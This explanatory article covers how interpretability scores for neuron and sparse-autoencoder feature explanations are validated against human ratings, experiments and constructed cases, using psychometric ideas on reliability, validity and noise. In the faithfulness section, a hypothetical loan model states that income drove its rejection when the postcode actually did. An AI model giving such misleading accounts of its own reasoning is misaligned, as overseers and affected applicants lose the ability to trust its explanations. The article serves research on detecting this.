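# Checking interpretability metrics against human-labeled reference data

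## Interpretability scores and the data used to check them

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer and produces a probability for each possible next word. It learns these transformations during training rather than following steps written by a programmer. Researchers want to describe in ordinary language what some of those numbers represent. There are too many for people to study one at a time, so language models now write most of the explanations and other language models grade them.

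Interpretability metrics can be wrong. Researchers test a metric by checking whether its scores track what they want to measure, which is called meta-evaluation. They compare the scores with reference data, which can be people's ratings, an expert's findings, or a case with a known answer.

### Neurons, features and explanations

A neuron in a language model is one position in a layer's list of intermediate numbers. For every token the model reads (a word or a piece of a word), the neuron takes a value, called its activation. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. Some neurons have an obvious function, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations,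 English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model represents more properties of text than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that takes the vector x of activations at one layer and rewrites it as a sum:

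x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, each f is zero or positive, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between x and its reconstruction and the total size of the f's. The second penalty pushes nearly all the f's to zero on any given token. Each entry in this dictionary is an SAE feature, and its f is its activation. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including several for Arabic script and several for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Researchers explain and score neurons and SAE entries in much the same way, so "feature" can refer to either.

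An SAE feature comes without an explanation, so a person or a language model has to read the text that activates it and write a short description of what it responds to. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 10 to 20 tokens as the typical length. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's explanations include "legal terms and court case references" and "parts of individual names, especially last names". Safety researchers now use SAE features too. Anthropic used them as one of several investigative tools in its 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used them to study the mechanisms behind misaligned answers in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. An investigator who relies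 on a wrong explanation can draw a wrong conclusion about the model.

### From passages to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the automated procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 of the model's neurons. Most later work keeps the procedure's four steps.

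1. Collect passages. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records the feature's activation on every token. The OpenAI team used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, by the account of Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text.
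2. Write the explanation. A language model, the explainer, receives some activating passages together with the activations and describes what they have in common. The OpenAI team gave it the five excerpts with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 passages.
3. Predict. A second model, the scorer, receives the explanation and a fresh set of passages without their activations. It predicts where the feature is active.
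4. Compare. The score is some measure of how well the predictions fit the real activations.

The choice of passages in the second step affects the result. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest examples writes concise, specific explanations that miss the feature's weaker activations. Using examples from the full range of activation strengths produces explanations that cover more but are sometimes too broad to be useful.

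Researchers have since changed how they write explanations a good deal, but scoring has changed less. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for instance, generates a sentence directly from a feature's direction, without using passages that activate the feature. In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* still used one model to explain each feature and a second to score the explanation on held-out text. As a sensible precaution, it then repeated the whole process with the two models' roles swapped.

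### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To see how the three common explanation scores work, suppose a feature responds to mentions of snow, ice and frost as weather, and the explainer has described it as "words for snow and ice". The scorer gets five new passages.

| Passage | Word | Real activation | Simulated activation | Detection answer | Fuzzing: marked word and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
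| The road was slick with ice | ice | 9 | 10 | yes | ice: yes |
| Snow fell on the village | snow | 7 | 9 | yes | snow: yes |
| Frost killed the tomatoes | frost | 6 | 8 | yes | frost: yes |
| She ordered vanilla ice cream | ice | 0 | 6 | yes | ordered: no |
| The committee meets on Tuesday | Tuesday | 0 | 0 | no | committee: no |

In simulation the scorer predicts a number for every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. (The table keeps one word per passage so that the arithmetic stays small.) The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations p, with ā and p̄ as their averages:

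r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

A perfect straight-line fit gives 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the truth give 0. Here r is 55.8 / √(69.2 × 63.2), or about 0.84. The ice cream lowers the score because the scorer predicted activity there and there was none. Guessing too high on the weather words lowers it little, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Chen (2026) proves in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the score unchanged.

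Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a handful of passages, half of them chosen because they activate the feature strongly. Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on a total of 640 tokens. Paulo and colleagues also objected to the aim of simulation. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so predicting its activations mostly means predicting whether it activates at all. They argued that an explanation should therefore work as a classifier that separates activating passages from the rest.

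Detection is the plainest version of that idea. The scorer reads each passage unmarked and answers yes or no: does it activate the feature? Chen scores the answers by balanced accuracy, which gives activating and non-activating passages equal weight however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages answered "yes" + share of non-activating passages answered "no")

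In the example, the scorer gets all three activating passages right and one of the other two, so the score is ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Fuzzing highlights some words in each passage, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones the explanation describes. In activating passages, the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature; in the others, they are chosen some other way, often at random. The scorer answers correctly on all five items, so the fuzzing score is 1.00, but this is partly luck. If the highlight in the dessert passage had landed on "ice", the scorer would have answered "yes" and the score would have dropped to 0.75.

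In the invented example, the same explanation of one feature scores 0.84, 0.75 or 1.00, depending on the scoring method. This can happen outside the example too. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explanation that identifies the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and comparatively badly on detection, and they recommend using both. They put the cost of scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation.

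Papers may also compute scores of the same name differently, so a detection score of 0.8 in one paper may not mean the same as 0.8 in another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) computes detection and fuzzing scores as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one.

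### Coherence scores and causal tests

Coherence scores measure whether the items grouped under a feature belong together, without using a written explanation. The standard form is the intruder test, which was first used on topic models, statistical tools that sort a collection's vocabulary into themes. People saw a theme's words plus one that didn't belong, and had to pick it out. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features. The judge, a person or a language model, sees four passages that activate the feature and one that does not, and names the odd one out. Guessing is right 20% of the time. They argue that skipping the explanation removes a step full of arbitrary choices. They also argue that a person might grasp what a feature responds to without being able to put it in a sentence, and they count such a feature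 as interpretable. A faster variant replaces the judge with a small model that converts passages into vectors, and measures whether the activating passages lie close together.

Causal faithfulness tests change something and see whether the explanation foresaw the result. Everything above concerns what activates a feature, and OpenAI gave a good example of why that can fall short: a neuron active on full stops might be signalling that a capital letter comes next, or it might be counting sentences. To find out, a researcher has to interfere. The OpenAI team's ablation score replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, slightly simplified, it is

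ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

where D(simulated) is the average shift in the model's output probabilities after the replacement, and D(mean) is the shift when the neuron is simply frozen at its average. A score of 1 means the predictions were as good as the real thing, and 0 means they were no better than a constant. Paulo and colleagues use another version: they strengthen a feature while the model writes and measure how much more probable the explanation becomes, to a scorer, in light of the altered text. One of their features makes the model produce words about reputation although nothing simple describes the text that activates it. The same logic extends to circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, and to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A researcher can switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether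 the behaviour survives, or alter a consideration that the written reasoning relies on and see whether the answer moves.

### Why the scores need checking

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* treats the simulation score as a measure of how faithfully a description represents the feature's behaviour. This common interpretation leaves out a lot, because the score depends on at least three things besides the feature.

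The snow feature's correlation can change even when its activations stay the same. With a vaguer explanation, "cold things", the scorer might predict 9 for the ice cream passage, and the correlation would fall from 0.84 to 0.63. With the original explanation, a better scorer might treat dessert as irrelevant and predict 0 for that passage, which would raise the correlation to 0.99. The correlation would also be 0.99 if the sample had not included the passage.

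Published results show that simulation scores can depend on the explainer's prompt, the simulator and the passages used for testing. When Lee and colleagues changed only the layout of the explainer's prompt, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but the difference vanished with GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues got higher scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator on the same explanations, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at pattern-matching. Cunningham and colleagues found much lower scores when they tested on random text alone. In one of the models that van der Ben and colleagues tested, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the design of the SAE, which these scores are often used to compare, accounted for less than 7%.

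A high score does not guarantee that an explanation is accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited explanations for the top 0.6% of the OpenAI neurons, which GPT-4 itself had rated as well explained. As predictions of when a neuron fires, these explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so about a third of the activations they predicted did not occur, and they missed half of the activations that did.

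Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it with changes that should not matter, such as a new random draw. Validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. Repeating a measurement can show whether it is reliable, but checking its validity requires outside evidence. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only reliability, which they describe as a precondition for any claim of validity.

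### Kinds of reference data

Human ratings are the most familiar kind of reference data. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations over 700 passages on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text up to a description of the activations. Lee and colleagues thought the task too demanding for hired crowds, so they rated the explanations themselves, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Small checks of this type have become routine. For example, *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, reports that its model judge matched human answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard, but raters see only the passages and an explanation, not the model's computation. They can therefore judge plausibility (how convincing the explanation is to a person) more directly than faithfulness (how closely it matches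 what the model computes).

Some reference data comes from experts who study a model at length. In the best-known case, researchers traced by hand which parts of GPT-2 small predict "Bob" as the next word in sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store, and Alice gave a snack to". A later benchmark made this task a standard test for automatic circuit-finding methods. A published analysis can serve as an answer key, but it is still a research finding and may be incomplete.

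Experiments on the model can also serve as the reference for a score that takes less compute. The OpenAI team considered ablation the better measure and correlation the one that needed less compute, and they compared the two before relying on correlation. Bricken and colleagues ran similar checks by hand. They set features to zero and recorded how the model's predictions changed, then held features at a high value and checked whether the generated text fit the interpretation.

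Researchers know the correct explanation when they build the test case themselves. The OpenAI team made "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that each follow a rule chosen in advance, and Lee and colleagues later used 19 of them to compare prompts. Atkinson and Feucht describe a function that rates any text by its closeness to a phrase such as "contains sarcasm", so the phrase itself is the correct explanation. However, it is debatable whether real features resemble these constructed cases.

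Random controls test a metric on something that should score low. Paulo and colleagues scored explanations assigned to features at random, and features from an SAE that had never been trained. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features still responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and a metric that rewards simple patterns could easily score them highly.

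## What agreement with human labels can establish

If an explanation score correlates at 0.5 with human ratings, the metric might be poor, the ratings might be noisy, or the metric might measure something the raters weren't judging. The correlation alone can't show which. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, where nobody can look up a person's true score, and much of the theory that AI researchers now borrow comes from two psychology papers from the 1950s.

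### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity both involve agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished them by how different the attempts are. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, agreement between very different methods shows validity, and many cases fall in between. Agreement between two detection scores from different random passages mostly shows reliability. Detection and fuzzing differ a little more, but they share an explanation and usually a scorer, so one flaw can affect both. Detection and an experiment on the model have much less in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence of validity.

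Measurements can also agree closely and be wrong in the same way. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a 2026 study of European Court of Human Rights cases, compared three human annotators with three language models as judges of legal reasoning. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but their shared pattern differed from the human consensus.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with cases where no accepted standard exists. A researcher can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but a trait like "compulsive rigidity" has no such standard. Suppose a test of rigidity records whether patients count the dots in a figure, and a researcher checks it against a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is no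 better evidence than counting dots. If the test and the psychiatrist disagree, the test may be right. Human ratings of explanations can have the same weakness as the psychiatrist's rating.

Their alternative, construct validation, was to state what else should be true if the test measures the trait, then check as many of those predictions as possible. A test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with sweating under threat and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class. When a prediction fails, the test, the other measure or the theory may be wrong. The results give a degree of support for an interpretation rather than a verdict that the test "is valid".

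One of their cases looks much like the simulation score. Psychologists had measured empathy by asking a judge to observe someone briefly and predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so they weren't good evidence of insight into one person. When a simulator predicts activations from an explanation, its predictions also depend partly on its own general tendencies.

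Campbell and Fiske added that a measure should not correlate strongly with things it isn't meant to measure. In school data from 1934, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. To detect cases like this, where the method matters far more than the trait, they proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. An interpretability researcher could ask people to rate explanations for accuracy and, separately, for fluency. If a metric meant to measure accuracy correlates equally well with both ratings, it has a problem, however high the correlations are.

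### How well benchmarks meet these standards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent a phenomenon, such as reasoning. An explanation score also combines a task and a scoring rule, and the phenomenon they represent is how well the explanation fits the feature.

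The team began with 46,114 conference articles, and 29 experts reviewed the ones that qualified. Of the reviewed articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers did not always agree. On 46 articles that the team reviewed twice, average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

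Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers:

1. define the phenomenon;
2. measure it and nothing else;
3. choose representative test items;
4. acknowledge the limits of reused data;
5. prepare for models that have already seen the test;
6. compare results statistically;
7. analyse the errors;
8. argue explicitly for construct validity.

Measuring only the quality of the explanation is probably the hardest requirement for an explanation score to meet, because the score also depends on the simulator. Error analysis is easier and would catch some of the cases where something else affects the score. For example, if an explanation scores badly because the scorer ignored the answer format, the low score is not evidence against the explanation.

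Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Model rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly. Rankings on capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial model releases, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Similarly, a metric with "faithfulness" in its name could correlate more strongly with metrics for other concepts than with other faithfulness metrics.

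### What raters are in a position to know

Studies of interpretability metrics put three quite different questions to raters:

- Is this concept in this passage?
- Do these items belong together?
- Did the model use this reason?

People are good authorities on whether a passage mentions snow, because what counts as mentioning snow depends on how people use words. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that where no ground truth exists, human judgement defines the correct label. Raters still make mistakes, and few could recognise both Arabic script and base64, but better instructions, more raters or experts can fix most of these problems.

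People are also good authorities on whether items belong together, if the researcher wants to know whether people can see the connection. If they can't, the feature is not interpretable to them, though the model may still use it.

Agreement with human labels does not show whether a model used the reason its explanation gives. Suppose two models reject the same loan application and both write that the applicant's income was too low, but the first relied on income and the second on the postcode. A rater who sees only the application, decision and explanation has no basis for labelling the two cases differently, though only the first model's explanation is true. Adding more raters would not help, even if they all agreed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness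 through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

Some studies use "faithfulness" for both kinds of question. Annotators in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) agreed strongly on whether an answer fits the written reasoning, which anyone can check in the text. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) had annotators judge from the text whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process.

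Explanations of what activates a feature are easier to check because no one has to guess what happens inside the model. To test whether a feature activates on mentions of snow, for example, people label which passages mention snow, and researchers compare those labels with a computer's record of where the feature activates.

### The argument against human judgements of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. Their argument has four premises:

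1. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.
2. To judge this, a person would have to understand that process, and anyone who understood it wouldn't need the explanation.
3. People who judge anyway respond to how convincing the explanation is, so their ratings measure plausibility.
4. For similar reasons, nobody can supply an answer key of faithful explanations. Human labels for the task itself don't help, because they reflect what the model *should* do, and researchers need to explain its mistakes as well.

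They also rejected usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they described plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation.

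Premise 2 is too strong. A researcher can spend months working out how a model handles one task and still want automatic explanations for everything else. The hand-traced analysis of GPT-2 small is an example, and constructed cases such as the neuron puzzles come with the correct explanation. This also weakens premise 4, because some answer keys exist. But those keys come from experiments or from how the cases were built, so they don't justify asking raters for their opinions.

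People can also take part without judging the explanation. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will do. Researchers then compare the prediction with the model's actual output, so an explanation gets no credit merely for sounding good. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model to make the predictions instead. Forward simulation is weak because it assumes that an explanation that predicts behaviour also describes the reasoning behind it. The two loan models would behave identically on every applicant whose income and postcode favour the same decision, so a good test needs applicants whose income and postcode conflict.

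Cronbach and Meehl's paper suggests a further reply, that plausibility could perhaps serve as a temporary standard, as touch once did for temperature. Early thermometers seemed credible because they agreed with touch, then replaced it as the standard once they proved more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. But heat acts on the skin, so touch carried information about temperature from the beginning. Raters have only the model's text to judge its computation by, and a model trained to write convincing text may write much the same thing whatever it computed. Progress beyond plausibility would have to come from experiments on the model.

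People have to decide what "faithful" should mean in a given setting. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria differ over what an explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine them. Its case study of the notices lenders send when they refuse credit shows how a specific setting can narrow the choice. But once people have agreed on what an explanation claims, whether the claim is true depends on the model.

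Jacovi and Goldberg are right that raters can't certify faithfulness by reading an explanation, but their broader conclusion, that human labels have no place in the evaluation, doesn't follow. Even plausibility needs to be measured more carefully than it usually is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to measuring it against a single human explanation, because people explain the same decision in different ways.

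### How noise limits a correlation

Labels contain noise even where people are the right authority, and so do automated scores. Random noise pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. To see how much, treat each observed value as a true value plus a random error, with errors unrelated to the true values and to each other. Reliability is then the share of the observed variance that comes from the true values. The errors leave the covariance between score and labels unchanged on average, but they increase both variances, which are in the denominator of the correlation. The result is:

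r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of score × reliability of labels)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.30, or about 0.49, which makes an excellent metric look mediocre.

| Case | True correlation | Reliability of score | Reliability of labels | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good metric, noisy data | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
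| Perfectly valid metric, same noise | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Perfectly valid, noise-free metric | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Less valid but steadier metric | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Good metric, averages of three | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Rater agreement therefore limits how well any metric can correlate with the labels. With label reliability of 0.6, even a flawless metric can be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.77, so a requirement of 0.8 is too strict. Noise in the metrics can also reverse a comparison between them. In the table, the less valid metric scores higher than the more valid one (0.53 to 0.49) only because it is less noisy.

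Averaging measurements improves reliability. If one measurement has reliability R, the average of k equally good ones has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Averaging three raters therefore raises reliability from 0.6 to 0.82, and averaging three scoring runs raises it from 0.5 to 0.75. Averaging has limits, because a score with zero reliability can't be expected to correlate with anything. Van der Ben and colleagues found a negative intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency, for simulation scores across repeated draws.

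Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does in a study of model judges. The corrected value is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. In the worked example, estimating the label reliability at 0.4 instead of 0.6 would give a corrected correlation of 1.10, which is impossible. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its own corrected results depend on trustworthy reliabilities, and that a common estimate is unstable for scales with only two items. *Articulation Upper Bounds* sensibly reports the observed correlations and the reliabilities beside the corrected values.

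The formula corrects only for random noise. If the raters and the scorer both score explanations higher for being fluent, this shared bias raises the correlation, and the correction raises it further.

### When a language model can replace human raters

A researcher who needs labels for thousands of explanations will probably get most of them from a language model. Researchers usually justify this by showing that the model's labels correlate with human labels on a sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a better test, which checks whether the model represents the group of raters at least as well as an individual rater does. The test needs at least three human raters and about 50 to 100 items.

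1. Leave out one rater. On each item, see whether the model or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters.
2. Work out the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus an allowance for the cost of human labour. The allowance was 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
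4. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people rate an explanation 3, 3 and 1, and the model gives it a 3. If we leave out the person who gave the 1, the model matches both remaining raters and that person matches neither. If we leave out either of the others, the model and that person tie, since each matches one of the two remaining raters.

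Their results show why a model's correlation with human ratings should be compared with the human raters' correlation with one another. GPT-4o's ratings of prompt quality correlated with human ratings at 0.47, and it passed the test. On images of skin lesions it reached 0.67 but failed, without a significant win against any human rater. The outcomes differed because the human raters' correlation with one another averaged 0.41 for prompts and 0.77 for lesions. The models date from 2024, but the need for this comparison does not depend on which models are tested.

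A single agreement figure also mixes easy items with disputed ones. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined a dataset in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people themselves. On items where every rater agreed, the model's figure was 0.83, against 1.00 for the people. That comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers selected those items for perfect human agreement, but the model's majority label was still wrong on 11% of them. Disputed items hide such errors because, when two people disagree, even a random third label agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other.

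Some items have more than one defensible rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that in such cases, common validation methods select a judge that performs 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several correct answers. Agreement also depends on the range of quality in the sample. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that ROUGE-1, an older metric that counts words shared by a summary and a reference text, has almost no correlation with human judgement among systems with very close scores. An explanation score could similarly separate good explanations from nonsense but be useless for choosing between two good explainers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that a high overall correlation also doesn't show that the same items are difficult for people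 and models.

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues propose a test without that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether disagreement rises by more than a set margin, 10% by default. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, and agreement on the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement to preserve.

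Both tests use human labels as the standard. A language model could therefore pass on the loan explanations by accepting the stated reason as readily as people do, even in the case where the postcode decided the outcome.

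## Explanation scores compared with human ratings

Researchers used human labels to explain neurons several years before they began using language models to write the explanations. The early work was on image classifiers, because people can outline a dog or a lamp in a picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (*Network Dissection*, 2017) gathered images whose pixels people had labelled with more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to whole objects. For each neuron, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how much those regions overlapped with the areas labelled as each concept. They used the concept with the largest overlap as the neuron's explanation.

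Crowd workers checked the explanations by looking at 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and answering whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the labelled images had few words for the simple colours and textures that early layers respond to. The percentages cover only neurons that people had managed to describe.

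Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the fixed list of concepts and instead had people look at the image regions that activated a neuron most strongly and write down what the regions had in common. The team collected tens of thousands of these descriptions in a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS. They used it to train an automatic describer, MILAN, and scored MILAN's output by its similarity to the human descriptions.

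Explanations that imitate those descriptions didn't predict neurons' general behavior well. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of explaining neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50, using a vision model to judge which images fit each explanation. MILAN's explanations had the lowest correlation with the neurons' activations, at 0.09.

### OpenAI's two checks

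In OpenAI's 2023 neuron study, contractors rated and ranked five explanations of the same neuron. They were also shown text excerpts with the neuron's activations highlighted, some strongly activating and some random. They tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently when the gap between the scores was larger.

Comparing explanations of the same neuron was a good choice, because differences between easy and hard neurons can't inflate the agreement between scores and human ratings. However, GPT-4's first attempts were too alike, so the team made the explanations more varied. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of how well the scores would match human ratings of near-identical explanations, which researchers would often have to choose between.

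The second check compared simulation scores with ablation scores, which come from testing the simulated activations inside the running model. The two scores rose together on average. But simulations with a correlation of 0.9 averaged an ablation score of only about 0.6 on a mix of strongly activating and random text, and about 0.3 on random text alone. A person comparing explanations with highlighted text could not have noticed this shortfall.

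### Small checks on detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI collected the human ratings used to check detection and fuzzing scores. These ratings cover fewer than nine passages per explanation, so one odd judgement can noticeably move an explanation's human average. The raters also graded on a four-point scale, while the scorer answered yes or no.

Percentage agreement can make such checks look better than they are. The *C²R* paper reports 97.3% agreement and a correlation of 0.74. If the answers were yes or no, and "yes" was equally common in people's answers and the model's, these figures imply that only about 5% of the answers were "yes" (or only about 5% were "no"). A judge that always gave the more common answer would then have matched people's answers about 95% of the time.

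### Why the strongest activations mislead

Crowd studies of neuron explanations have typically shown raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier responds to snow, and its 15 strongest images are all snowy landscapes. Both "snow" and "outdoor scene" fit all 15 images. To tell the two explanations apart, raters would need to see a beach or a meadow that leaves the neuron inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that looking only at top activations measures recall, the share of the neuron's activity that an explanation covers.

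An explanation can also be too narrow. One ResNet-50 neuron in *Beyond Top Activations* responds to both trains and invertebrates. If trains happened to fill the top 15 images, raters would give "trains" the highest rating.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, see an explanation and 15 images and select the images in which the concept is present. They don't see the neuron's activations or judge the explanation itself. The score is the correlation, across the whole image collection, between their labels and the neuron's recorded activations. This is much like detection with people as the scorers, and people are well placed to recognize whether a concept is present in an image.

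Human labels are expensive to collect. A worker earns 5 cents for labeling a page of 15 images and Amazon charges another cent, so each label costs 0.4 cents. Evaluating one explanation of one neuron with three labels for each of 50,000 images costs $600. Evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

### Choosing which images to label

Labelling a random sample takes less work but works badly for rare concepts. The images came from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images of each of 1,000 classes. A random sample of 180 images has about a five in six chance of containing no images of a given class, in which case no correlation can be computed for that class.

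*Beyond Top Activations* instead uses importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and corrects for having done so. The correlation is an average of products, one per image, of the standardised activation ā and the standardised label c̄. The images that matter most are those with large products, so the ideal sampling probability is

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x)|

Nobody knows the labels before the study, so the researchers fill them in with guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The actual sampling rule mixes in some plain random sampling:

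q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

Here p is the uniform distribution. The mixture gives every image some chance of selection, including images where SigLIP is wrong. Each selected image gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), so an image that was 100 times more likely to be selected than under uniform sampling counts for a hundredth as much. This weighting means that SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate noisier but don't bias it towards SigLIP's scores.

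The method needed about one-thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy, but the benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. SigLIP detected the concepts of about half the neurons almost perfectly, and for these the average relative error with 180 images fell from 0.68 to 0.09. For neurons whose concepts it detected little better than chance, the error fell only from 0.271 to 0.268.

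### Combining noisy ratings

The crowd workers answered wrongly about 23% of the time. For a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images, one worker labelling every image would give about 39 correct "yes" answers and about 11,500 false ones, so the correlation would almost vanish even if the explanation were perfect.

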